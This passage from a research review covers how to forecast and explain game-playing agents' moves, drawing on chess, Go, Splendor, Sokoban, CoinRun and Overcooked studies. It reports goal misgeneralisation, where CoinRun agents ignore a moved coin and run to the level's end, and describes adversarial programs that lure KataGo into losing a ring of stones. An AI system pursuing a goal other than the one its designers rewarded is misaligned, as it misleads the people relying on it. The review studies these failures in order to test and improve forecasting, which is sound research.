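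A forecaster with access to the network can catch this error at the first move by comparing the plan with the final output. If they disagree, the network will play the move in the output. But the forecaster then has no forecast for later moves, because the decoded line starts with a move that the network will not play. The 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles does not measure how well the probe forecasts these later moves, because Sandmann and colleagues gave it the correct first move's destination. It therefore predicted how play would continue if Leela made that move.

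The same problem can arise later in a line. Leela recomputes its policy every turn, so it might begin a winning line and then play something safer instead of the third move. The tests of the third move excluded such cases by using only lines in which Leela's policy favoured each of its own moves when its turn came. Ordinary games aren't filtered this way, and none of these studies trained a probe to predict the moves Leela went on to play in them.

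Still, Leela seems to have played the right move in roughly three quarters of the hard puzzles where it had found it. The selection that produced the 8,648 forgotten puzzles also produced 23,601 solved ones, in which Leela represented the winning line and played it. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 88.6%, and the reported recovery rates imply that it forgot only about 450 (4.5%).

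The final layer also corrects many mistakes. In the solved puzzles, the second-to-last layer ranks the correct move first only 76.7% of the time, and the final layer raises it to first in the rest. A forecaster who relied on the second-to-last layer because of the forgotten puzzles would therefore mispredict Leela's next move in almost a quarter of the solved ones.

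## How far ahead a forecast can reach: chance, opponents and unfamiliar positions

Even a perfect model of an agent will sometimes mispredict its later moves, because those moves can depend on cards nobody has seen or choices an opponent has not yet made. In such games, the best possible accuracy is below 100%, and in simple cases we can calculate it.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let x be everything the forecaster observes and y be what it tries to predict, such as the agent's next move or its next five. If the forecaster answers ŷ(x), it is right in that situation with probability P(ŷ(x) | x). No answer can beat the most probable y, so

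$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_x P(x)\,P(\hat y(x)\mid x)\;\le\;\sum_x P(x)\,\max_y P(y\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the highest possible top-1 accuracy, which a forecaster reaches by always naming the most probable answer. A forecaster that guesses in proportion to the probabilities does worse. If the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, it is right 54% of the time instead of 70%.

The table works out the ceiling in four invented situations:

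| What the forecaster must predict | What decides it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The next move of a greedy agent with no memory | The current board | 100% |
| The next move of an agent that samples its moves | Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% | 70% |
| A greedy agent's move after a card draw | It buys the new card if it is one of 9 out of 36, and otherwise takes gems | 75% |
| A greedy agent's move after an opponent's reply | The opponent has replies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the agent answers the first and third with the same move | 70% |

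The agents in the last two rows make no random choices, yet their moves are as uncertain as those of the agent that samples. How much the opponent's choice of reply matters depends on how the agent would respond to each one. The ceiling on forecast accuracy would be 100% if the agent made the same move after all three replies, and 50% if it made a different move after each.

The ceiling also depends on what is being forecast. Suppose a Splendor agent is certain to buy whichever card comes up next in position 3, and 36 cards are equally likely. The ceiling is then 100% for predicting the position but 2.8% for predicting the card, which may partly explain why Damette and colleagues' tree was so much worse at naming cards. Extra information can raise the ceiling but never lowers it. A forecaster that had seen the order of the deck could name the card every time.

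When the forecast covers several moves, the most probable sequence may not begin with the most probable move. For example, an agent might go left 60% of the time and right 40%. After going left it picks one of three moves with equal probability, and after going right it always makes the same move. A forecaster scored only on the first move should predict "left", but one scored on getting both moves right should predict the sequence that starts with "right", which has a probability of 40%, while each sequence that starts with "left" has a probability of 20%.

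Anyone with a copy of the agent and the rules can estimate the ceiling on forecast accuracy by replaying a position many times with the deck reshuffled. A forecaster's confidence is not a substitute for this estimate. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image-generating networks to solve chess puzzles by marking the next move on a picture of the board. When they used one of these networks to assign probabilities to all the legal moves, the top-ranked move had an average probability of 71.4% and was right 67.0% of the time. The ceiling was close to 100%, because the board determines the solution and another move was about as good in only 0.2% of the starting positions. Nearly all the network's errors therefore came from what it had not learned.

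### An opponent is a second player to forecast

To forecast a greedy agent's next turn but one, even someone with a copy of it needs a model of the other player. Suppose the agent plays a in position s, the opponent replies with b, and μ gives the agent's greedy choice in any position. The probability that the agent's next move is a′ is

$$P(a'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b\,:\,\mu(s_{ab})=a'}\rho(b\mid s_a)$$

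where $s_a$ is the position after the agent's move, $s_{ab}$ is the position after the reply, and ρ is the opponent's policy. The copy shows how the agent would answer each reply, but all the uncertainty comes from ρ.

Damette and colleagues' game tree treated ρ as random. A program trained by self-play usually takes both sides' moves from its own policy. This works when it plays itself, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it is a mistake against a different opponent. They trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position, and they used it to predict KataGo's replies while searching.

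The researchers tested two models of KataGo. The policy-only model took each reply directly from KataGo's policy output, without search. The search model ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplied the computation by the number of positions that KataGo examines per move. One attacker, trained against KataGo without search, played against a version that searched eight positions per move. It won 15% of its games with the policy-only model and 88% with the search model. These are win rates, not forecasting scores, but the gap suggests that even a little search can make a program's raw policy a poor guide to its play.

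A classifier trained on recorded games needs no separate model of the opponent, but its forecasts may fail when the agent plays a new opponent. A Splendor agent whose usual opponents ignore expensive cards will often complete its long-term purchases. If a new opponent buys those cards first, the agent will buy other things, even though its policy has not changed.

### Predicting several moves at once

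Training a network to predict a whole line of play can make it better at predicting the next move. Razlighi and colleagues showed this with networks that generate short videos. One version learned to draw only the first move of a solution and the board that follows. Another learned to draw up to eight moves, including the opponent's replies in chess. Both had the same examples and the same number of training steps, and the researchers scored only the first move:

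| Task | Trained on the first move | Trained on the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 80,000 puzzles | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| Chess, 400,000 puzzles | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Chess, 1 million puzzles | 33.7% | 41.7% |
| Finding the cheapest route across a map | 82.5% | 95.0% |
| Connect Four, hard positions | 65.4% | 64.5% |

The difference in Connect Four is too small to be meaningful, so the benefit is not universal.

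A purpose-built maze shows how learning to predict later moves can help a network choose the first one. The agent must choose between two corridors that are identical except for a wall some distance down one of them. After the same amount of training, the network that had learned only first moves chose correctly when the wall was one or two squares away, but did no better than chance from five squares onwards. The network that had learned to draw the next eight moves was almost always right up to eight squares and 91.6% accurate at twelve. Drawing the route connects the first move to the distant wall through a series of short steps, each of which is easy to learn. With eight times as much training, the first-move network solved every test maze, so in this case learning the later moves sped up training but was not necessary for solving the mazes.

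The network does not seem to use the future it draws when it chooses a move. Fixing the frames that show the opponent's reply to either a strong reply or a weak one changed the first move in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles.

Tian and Zhu (2015) had found a similar benefit in Go a decade earlier. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, they trained a network on records of human games to predict the next few moves by both players. It predicted the immediate next move about two percentage points more often than an earlier network by other researchers. Training on two or three moves instead of one raised its win rate against the Go program Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points, and training on more than three added less.

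The later moves in such a forecast are much less reliable than the first. The video network trained on a million chess puzzles drew the correct first move in 41.7% of puzzles, the correct reply in 20.1% and the correct third move in 12.2%. Through the third move, it got each new move right about 40% of the time when all the earlier ones were right, so most of the decline came from accumulated errors.

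Razlighi and colleagues therefore recommend playing only the first drawn move against an opponent and predicting again after the reply. They checked this on 1,411 puzzles in which the network had drawn the first move and the reply correctly. The third move in the original drawing was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a new prediction from the same board. Because the drawn reply was correct in all these puzzles, an unexpected reply can't explain the difference. The network was better at the first move of a drawing than at the third. On maps with no opponent, following the drawing and predicting again after every move worked about equally well.

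The drawn replies were also too favorable to the network's own side. The network drew the opponent's best reply 51.4% of the time after a correct first move, but only 28.6% of the time after a wrong one. The replies it drew after wrong moves left its side's chance of winning 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. A forecaster with this bias would expect opponents not to exploit the agent's mistakes, and would then misjudge how the agent has to respond.

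Tian and Zhu's network predicts what a human expert would play, and the video network predicts the solution to a puzzle, so neither forecasts a particular agent's actions. The same training method could use an agent's own recorded moves as the target, and Chung and colleagues did train their Sokoban forecasters on five moves at once. They did not compare these with forecasters trained on a single move, so it is unknown whether the longer target helped.

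### When two rules stop agreeing

The ceiling assumes a forecaster with the correct probabilities. A forecaster that learns from game records has to infer them, and two rules may both fit ordinary play but predict different behaviour in unfamiliar positions.

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. A forecaster that learned from these games might predict that the agent will go to the coin, and another might predict that it will go to the right. Their predictions would match on any level with the coin there, so testing them on more such levels cannot distinguish between them.

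When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The forecaster that expected the agent to go to the coin would be wrong about its route, but might still predict fairly well whether it gets the coin, because the coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, although it wasn't seeking it, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

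The agent's value estimates would also have misled a forecaster. Langosco's group changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, so a forecaster relying on it would have expected the agent to stop there. The agent instead kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it.

Both the agent and the forecaster need training data that includes situations where the rules lead to different actions. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows in theory that if such situations are rare enough in training, an agent can pursue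 the wrong goal and still score almost as well as possible. Training to minimise the agent's worst shortfall is provably more robust than training to maximise its average score. Someone with a copy of a finished agent can improve the forecaster without retraining the agent, by moving the coin, running the agent and adding the results to the forecaster's records.

This only works if the forecaster's designer thinks to move the coin. Guessing which rule an agent has learned is also unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) also trained convolutional networks with PPO to find objects in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered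 more than colour.

Brown and Young did, however, find a regular pattern in how agents behave in unfamiliar mazes. They trained 298 agents to find an object of one colour and shape, and gave most of them a second stage of training on a different object. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and running each agent 100 times per pair. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

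$$P(\text{A rather than B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs of objects. The agents never had to choose between these objects during training, so this consistency was not guaranteed.

The researchers also predicted the choices from the agents' training history alone. Their method represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and adds up the relevant numbers to get an object's value. It then simulates how training on an object would change them. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, training raises the object's two numbers equally until their sum reaches a fixed target:

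| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross, with a target of 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The red ring already had a value of 2 when the second stage began because of its colour, so "ring" gained only 1. If this agent must choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, the cross scores 2 and the ring 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that it prefers the cross, even though its most recent training was on a ring. Real agents also tended to keep their early preferences, and they learned less about the new feature when both objects shared another one.

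The full method made better predictions than the alternatives Brown and Young tested, including one that considered only the last stage of training. It could also predict agents with two training stages when fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture how that order affects behaviour. The study is good evidence that behaviour can be predictable for new combinations of objects. But the agents all had the same architecture and played the same kind of maze, so the study provides little evidence about forecasting an agent in a new game.

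### Strong Go programs in unusual positions

Even highly skilled agents can fail this way. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into leaving a large ring of KataGo's stones open to capture. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it could examine ten million positions per move.

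A forecaster that assumed good play would have expected KataGo to save the stones. A classifier trained on KataGo's normal games would have had few or no examples of such rings. An exact copy of KataGo would have predicted the blunder, but only if someone had thought to run it on such a position. The blunders were quite predictable for anyone who knew the pattern. After the researchers found it, human experts could reproduce it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

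Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. Each time, they trained new attackers against the repaired program:

| Repair | Against the attack it was meant to stop | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo practised from hand-made positions containing rings | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 65% of games when it searched 4,096 positions per move |
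| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | Each version soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on | Lost 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move |
| A transformer replaced the convolutional network | Still vulnerable to ring attacks | Still vulnerable to ring attacks |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people found no harder to defend against. One was completely different and led KataGo to give away two stones. After KataGo's developer added examples of the newer attacks to its training, another attacker still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Since changing the network's architecture had not helped, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would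 choose. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as a known weakness of KataGo.

These experiments measured wins and losses, and nobody has reported how accurately a move forecaster performs in the same positions. They still suggest how to test one. Each repair that involved extra training looked successful until someone searched for a new failure. An average over normal games would also hide such failures. If a forecaster is right 87% of the time in ordinary positions and always wrong in the 1% that are unusual, its overall accuracy is still 86%. A better test would include positions found by deliberately searching for the forecaster's errors.

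### Training agents to be more predictable

Instead of improving the forecaster, designers can change the agent. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, trained agents to maximise

$$\text{discounted reward}-k\times\text{entropy rate}$$

The entropy rate measures how uncertain the next state is, on average, given the states before it. The designer chooses k, and a larger k puts more weight on predictability.

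In a simulated motorway, where the reward favours speed and penalises collisions, the agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k = 1, average speed fell to 5.05, from 5.62 for an ordinary PPO agent. The episodes lasted longer, so the total reward rose from 18.88 to 20.89, but the reward per step fell by roughly 9%. Whether predictability made the agents worse here depends on whether the designer cares more about speed or longer episodes.

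To make training practical, the researchers estimate only the uncertainty that remains after the agent has chosen its action. In a game without chance, such as Sokoban, that uncertainty is zero for every policy, so the method would have no effect. The method rewards an agent for staying away from unpredictable parts of its environment, such as other cars, not for choosing moves an observer would expect.

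*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) rewards agents for predictable actions. A second network learns to predict each action, and the agent gets a bonus when that network assigns the action a high probability. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, agents trained with the bonus scored higher than agents trained with the same algorithm without it. On one of these tasks, humanoid walking, the average score rose from 317 to 479. Two earlier methods of encouraging simple behaviour scored lower than the algorithm without the bonus, one on all six tasks and the other on five.

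Regular movement is useful for walking, so these tasks are a favourable case. The researchers also measured predictability by how small a file they could compress the recorded movements into, and did not test whether an outside forecaster did better. The network that awards the bonus receives the states before and after the action, and working out the action from both is much easier than forecasting it before it happens.

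A simple policy can also be hard to predict. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a policy's complexity by how much its choices depend on the state, and finds that simpler policies earn less reward. An agent that ignores the board and picks one of four moves at random has zero complexity by this measure, but its next move can be forecast with at most 25% accuracy. A greedy agent that uses the same four moves equally often, depending on the board, is far more complex, yet its next move can be forecast with up to 100% accuracy.

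Rewarding an agent for being predictable can also keep it from making progress. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a maze in which a planner tries to make the moves that an observer considers most likely. Without a small penalty for each step, the planner could get stuck repeating an expected move that took it nowhere.

In competitive games, making an agent easier to predict can unavoidably make it easier to beat. You et al. give poker as an example of a game that requires unpredictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest policy is to choose each option a third of the time, which limits any forecaster to 33% accuracy. If an agent instead plays rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, a forecaster can reach 50%, but an opponent who notices can always play paper, winning half the rounds and losing only a quarter.

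## Whether a correct forecast explains the policy

Damette and colleagues planned to use forecasts as explanations, but they never tested whether knowing a Splendor agent's next purchase helped anyone understand its play. Suppose the agent takes a red, a green and a blue gem, and a forecaster correctly predicts that it will buy card 17. A human partner who sees the forecast knows what the agent will probably spend the gems on, but not why it prefers card 17 to a similar card beside it, or whether it would have taken the same gems if card 17 had not been there.

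### Why a forecast might count as an explanation

A recorded game already contains the agent's later moves, so nobody has to write the correct answers by hand to train a forecaster or check its forecasts. Explanations in words are much harder to check, because a trained network contains no list of reasons to compare them with. Two chess experts might give different reasons for the same move, and both might sound plausible.

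Forecasting also avoids disagreement about what an explanation is. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* that researchers define a good explanation so differently that their results are hard to compare. Researchers with different definitions can still agree on whether an agent bought card 17.

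A forecast of a goal also resembles the explanations people give each other. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, give the example of a cook who has just put a pot on the hob. Asked why, the cook will talk about wanting pasta carbonara, not about the pot being full of water and the hob being free. The purchase that Damette and colleagues planned to show beside each proposed move would likewise give a goal as the reason for the move.

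Interpretability researchers call the link between prediction and understanding *simulatability*. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By this standard, a very deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a small neural network. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a corresponding experiment in which people see an explanation and an input, then predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In this sense, simulatability is how well a person who has an explanation can predict what the system will do.

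Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, give the reasoning behind such tests. An explanation should help people build a mental model of the agent, and they can run that model in their heads to predict what it will do in new situations. Their predictions therefore measure the quality of the mental model and, indirectly, of the explanation. The natural measure of an explanation's value is the improvement it brings:

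$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

The subtraction matters because people who know a game can often predict a move without knowing anything about the agent. If the agent can win immediately, almost everyone will expect it to.

### Why it might not

Simulatability concerns a person's forecasts, but most forecasters in this field are machines. An exact copy of a greedy agent predicts its next move perfectly but is no easier for a person to understand than the original. Training a separate classifier doesn't help if it is another neural network, since even the small one that Damette and colleagues trained had about 6,900 weights.

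A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a Splendor agent buys whichever affordable card carries the most points, and in its recorded games those cards are mostly blue. A forecaster might learn that the agent buys blue cards and be right most of the time. A partner who believed this would misunderstand the agent, but the mistake would show only when the agent could afford both a low-scoring blue card and a high-scoring green one. Similarly, observers could not tell whether the CoinRun agents were heading for the coin or for the end of the level until researchers moved the coin.

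Koujalgi and colleagues make a related objection to explanations that fit a second, simpler model to an agent's inputs and outputs. This approach doesn't examine the agent's internal workings. They consider it useful for understanding the agent but poorly suited to debugging it.

The objection is strongest against claims about how a network computes its moves. Researchers can test those claims by intervening on the network's activations, as they did in Sokoban. Claims about which facts on the board affect the agent's choice can be tested by changing the board instead. A person with a copy of the Splendor agent can show it a board with the two cards' points swapped and see which card it buys. A simple rule that predicts the agent correctly on such altered boards describes its behaviour well, even if nothing in the network resembles the rule.

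### Surrogates that people can read

One reply to the opacity objection is to build the forecaster from parts that people can read. A simpler model that reproduces an agent's choices is a *surrogate*, and the share of choices it gets right is its *fidelity*. For a greedy agent μ and a surrogate g, tested on N positions,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,g(s_i)=\mu(s_i)\,]$$

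where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two moves match and 0 if they don't. A useful surrogate needs high fidelity on positions it has not seen, and it has to be small enough for a person to follow.

Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, tried this in 43 board games, including chess, Go, Hex and Tic-Tac-Toe. Their agents were much simpler than the networks in earlier sections. Each policy gives a move a score

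$$z(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

where φ records, as a list of zeros and ones, which small patterns surround the move, and θ contains a learned weight for each pattern. One pattern, for instance, matches moves that complete or break a line of five black pieces. The policy then converts the scores into probabilities. Every part of this calculation is readable, but a full policy can use 472 to 852 patterns, depending on the game, and nobody can add up that many weights in their head.

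The researchers therefore trained decision trees on the policies. Each tree rates one candidate move in a given position, using a few yes-or-no questions about the surrounding patterns. Earlier trees took a position and selected from a list of every possible move, which works when the options are "left", "right" and "jump" but is a problem in a game such as chess, which has thousands. A tree five questions deep can use at most 31 patterns, and a person checking a move has to answer no more than five questions.

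Soemers and colleagues tried trees that rated moves in several ways. Some reproduced the policy's raw scores, which mean little to a person until compared with those of other moves. Others sorted moves into the best quarter, the middle half and the worst quarter, or estimated how close a move came to the policy's top-scoring move. The trees that were easier to read generally played worse, while those that reproduced raw scores played nearly as well as the full policies.

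These results measure playing strength, and the study does not report how often a tree chose the same move as the policy. Strength is a poor substitute for fidelity, because a tree can be more useful to a player than the original policy without describing that policy accurately. The researchers used the trees and the full policies to guide a tree search in 30 games. Guided by trees three questions deep that copied the raw scores, the search won an average of 70% of its games against the same search without guidance, compared with 58% when guided by the full policies. The trees probably did better because they took less time to compute, which left more time for searching.

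The trees also show how correlated patterns lead to rival explanations. The researchers printed two trees for Tic-Tac-Toe, each limited to a single question. One question is whether the move blocks an opponent's line. The other is whether the move has empty cells diagonally on both sides, which on a 3×3 board is possible only in the centre. A reader of the first tree would think that the agent chooses moves mainly to block, and a reader of the second would think that it chooses them mainly to take the centre.

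The second pattern differs slightly from "play in the centre" because it stops matching once pieces fill the wrong corners. The two rules nearly always agree because these agents usually take the centre on the first move. In chess, by contrast, "move a pawn diagonally" and "capture with a pawn" agree because the rules of the game allow a pawn to move diagonally only when it captures. Both phrases would predict an agent's pawn moves equally well.

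The first rule in one Hex tree discouraged moves in the second ring of cells from the edge. Soemers and colleagues knew of no tactical reason for this and suspected it came from the limited skill of the players that generated the training games. An explanation of an agent ought to reveal such oddities, because they distinguish the agent from a good player. But without a fidelity score, we can't tell how much of the agent's behaviour the rule accounts for. Another Hex tree rated nearly every move the same. It gave moves that matched its pattern a 98% probability of a rating in the middle half, and other moves 93%, so the pattern is of almost no use to a player choosing a move.

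*Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) builds the questions from short programs instead of patterns. The method generates random programs that compare cells of the board, repeatedly mutates and recombines them, and saves one every 50 generations. It then trains a decision tree to predict the agent's moves from the programs' outputs and discards the programs the tree doesn't need. The agent was a minimax program, which chooses moves by looking ahead and assuming the opponent will make the best replies.

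| | Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions | 319 | 439 |
| Programs saved | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Programs the tree needed | 21 | 379 |
| Positions per program | 15 | 1.2 |

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the tree is easy to follow. For one position, it checks that the agent has pieces in the first two cells of a column and that the third is empty, then predicts that the agent will play there. In Connect 4, Eberhardinger and colleagues found the tree too large to understand. They attribute this partly to programs that examine only one or two cells, and suggest adding more general operations such as counting pieces. The tree also uses almost as many programs as there are positions, so it may have nearly memorized the games. The study reports no accuracy on either game, so it is unclear whether even the Tic-Tac-Toe tree would predict the agent's moves in new positions.

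The minimax program has no rule about columns; it completes the column because its search finds a win there. Even a perfect tree would leave out this search. It would describe only when the program makes the move, though that may be all an opponent wants to know.

Process mining, which businesses use to reconstruct their procedures from computer logs, has produced less convincing results. In *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining*, Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025) applied it to a search program that played checkers with three pieces a side. They recorded 100 games for each setting and turned the logs into diagrams of which moves can follow which.

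Their main measure was replay fitness, which is high if the diagram can reproduce the recorded games. One algorithm scored a perfect 1.00 in all the tests that varied the amount of search, while another scored as low as 0.10. But a diagram that allowed any move to follow any other would also score 1.00, because it would reproduce every game, and it would predict nothing. *Precision* would reveal this problem because it falls when a diagram allows behaviour that never occurred, but Qian and colleagues could not compute it with their software. They also replaced the pieces' coordinates with directions such as "left, up", so the diagram can't show where on the board a move took place.

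The full diagrams, like the full Connect 4 tree, were too complex to read, so the researchers illustrated the method with a log of ten events. They acknowledge that such a small log may not represent the program's strategy.

### Policy graphs and the intention to serve soup

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a surrogate called a *policy graph*, a map of an agent's recorded behaviour that includes where its moves lead. A person first chooses simple facts that describe the game, such as "the agent is holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". All positions with the same facts become one point on the map. A program then counts how often the agent took each action at each point and where it ended up. The program doesn't need access to the agent itself.

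The researchers add goals that a human observer suspects the agent of having. In Overcooked, the cooking game from the Splendor section, one such goal is to serve soup. The graph defines the agent's "intention" to achieve goal d from state s as the probability that it eventually will. If the goal is not immediately within reach, this is the average over the states that could come next:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,I_d(s')$$

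Suppose an agent is carrying soup. It has an 80% chance of reaching the serving counter next, and from there it serves the soup 90% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, its partner gets in the way, and it serves the soup only 30% of the time. Its intention to serve is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

The same numbers can answer a question about a single action. The graph compares the intention now with the average intention after action a:

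$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,I_d(s')-I_d(s)$$

If moving right always takes the agent to the counter, it raises the intention to serve soup from 0.78 to 0.90. The answer to "Why did you move right?" is then that it made serving soup more likely. In this report's terms, the intention is an event forecast with no fixed horizon, and the explanation is the change an action makes to that forecast.

Users choose a threshold below which the graph attributes no intention to the agent. A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour but makes the explanations less reliable, because many of the attributed goals will not come about. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report how much of the time the agent has an attributed intention and how often it fulfils such intentions, so users can see the trade-off at a given threshold.

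Graphs built from 1,500 episodes of play by several pairs of agents showed that, in a small kitchen, two agents trained together had divided the work, with one cooking and the other serving. Another agent had been trained to play with an imitation of a human. When it held a dish in front of a finished pot of soup, its intention to serve was only 50.5%. The graph also revealed why, which a forecast of the next action alone would not have done. The agent's partner was often fetching a dish at the same moment and would then get stuck holding it and stop cooking, so the agent frequently gave up serving and left the soup to the partner.

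An agent can have a high "intention" to bring about an event without directing its behaviour at it, because the calculation requires only that the event usually happens. A ball rolling down a slope towards a hole would have an intention of 1 to reach the hole. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, a longer account of the method, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) recognize that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous and may not be strictly correct. They defend it as practical because people do it anyway and the graph at least lets them check their guesses against evidence.

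A better test of purpose would be to block the agent's usual route to the counter. If the agent finds another route, the case for a goal becomes much stronger, since the ball would just stop. The graph can't predict the result unless similar obstacles appeared in the recorded games, because it has no estimates for actions that weren't recorded. For the same reason, it often can't explain why an agent did not do something else.

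The observer's guesses about the agent's goals also limit what the graph can explain. In one kitchen described in the longer account, the agent trained with the imitation human never reached a position where it could achieve any of the suggested goals, so the graph could explain none of its behaviour. The facts chosen to describe the game can also omit a difference that affects the agent's choices. Neither account tests whether people who use the graph understand or predict the agent better.

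### Showing likely, best and worst continuations

Other researchers present the forecast as the explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) answer the question "What is likely to happen from here?" with three continuations: a probable one, the best possible one for the agent and the worst possible one. The agent follows its own policy in all three, and only the chance events differ.

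Computing the exact best and worst cases can become impractical as the continuations get longer. The researchers therefore treat the environment as a player and train two versions of it, a favourable one that learns to help the agent and a hostile one that learns to harm it. To produce an explanation, the program runs the agent with each version for a few steps.

One test was Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent crosses slippery ice and tries not to fall into holes. It goes in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. In the other test, four drones had to spread out over a windy area without hitting trees or each other. The researchers compared each continuation with 10,000 random ones from the same position. The scores are the average share of random continuations that were no better than the supposed best case or no worse than the supposed worst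 case:

| Test | Starting positions | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Drones | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On the larger lake, about 18% of random continuations therefore ended better than the one presented as the best. Saulières and colleagues note that the method is less reliable in positions the agent rarely visits, because the artificial environments have had little training there. People may also want explanations most in those positions.

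The probable continuation is a weak forecast in a game with this much chance. Each move on the ice has three equally likely results, so five moves can play out in up to 243 equally likely ways, and the one shown to the user has a probability of about 0.4%. The user could easily mistake it for what the agent expects or for what will usually happen.

The worst case is more informative. On a specially designed lake, the agent had learned a route on which no slip could take it into a hole, and the hostile environment learned nothing because it could never succeed. No single forecast of the agent's path would have revealed this fact about the whole policy. In a competitive game, the hostile environment would be a strong opponent. A Splendor player could see what the agent would do if an opponent kept taking the cards the agent was trying to get.

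The method adds nothing in a game without chance, such as Sokoban, because a greedy agent's three continuations are identical. Saulières and colleagues did not test it with users.

### When people do the forecasting

Koujalgi and colleagues did test people, using a larger version of Tic-Tac-Toe in which players take turns placing pieces on a 9×4 board and try to get four in a row. They recruited 86 people who did not study computer science and divided them into eight groups. One group received no explanations. The others saw one, two or three charts of how the agent, a neural network, had scored every square on its earlier moves. The score was the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing.

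Participants watched the agent play three games, then predicted its next move at four points in another game. The board has 36 squares. The paper sometimes gives the number of options as 144, which is the number of squares multiplied by the four pieces in a winning line, but a player chooses only a square.

| Prediction | Correct answers out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 |

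The fourth prediction was easy because the agent could win immediately. On the second and third, people did no better than chance, since random guessing among about 30 free squares would also produce about three correct answers. But their guesses were far from random. For the second prediction, 62% chose the same square, which the agent had ranked among its four best options.

When almost everybody is right or almost everybody is wrong, researchers can't tell whether an explanation helped. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own preferences. If the agent plays â and a person predicts a, the *loss in value* is

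$$V(\hat a)-V(a)$$

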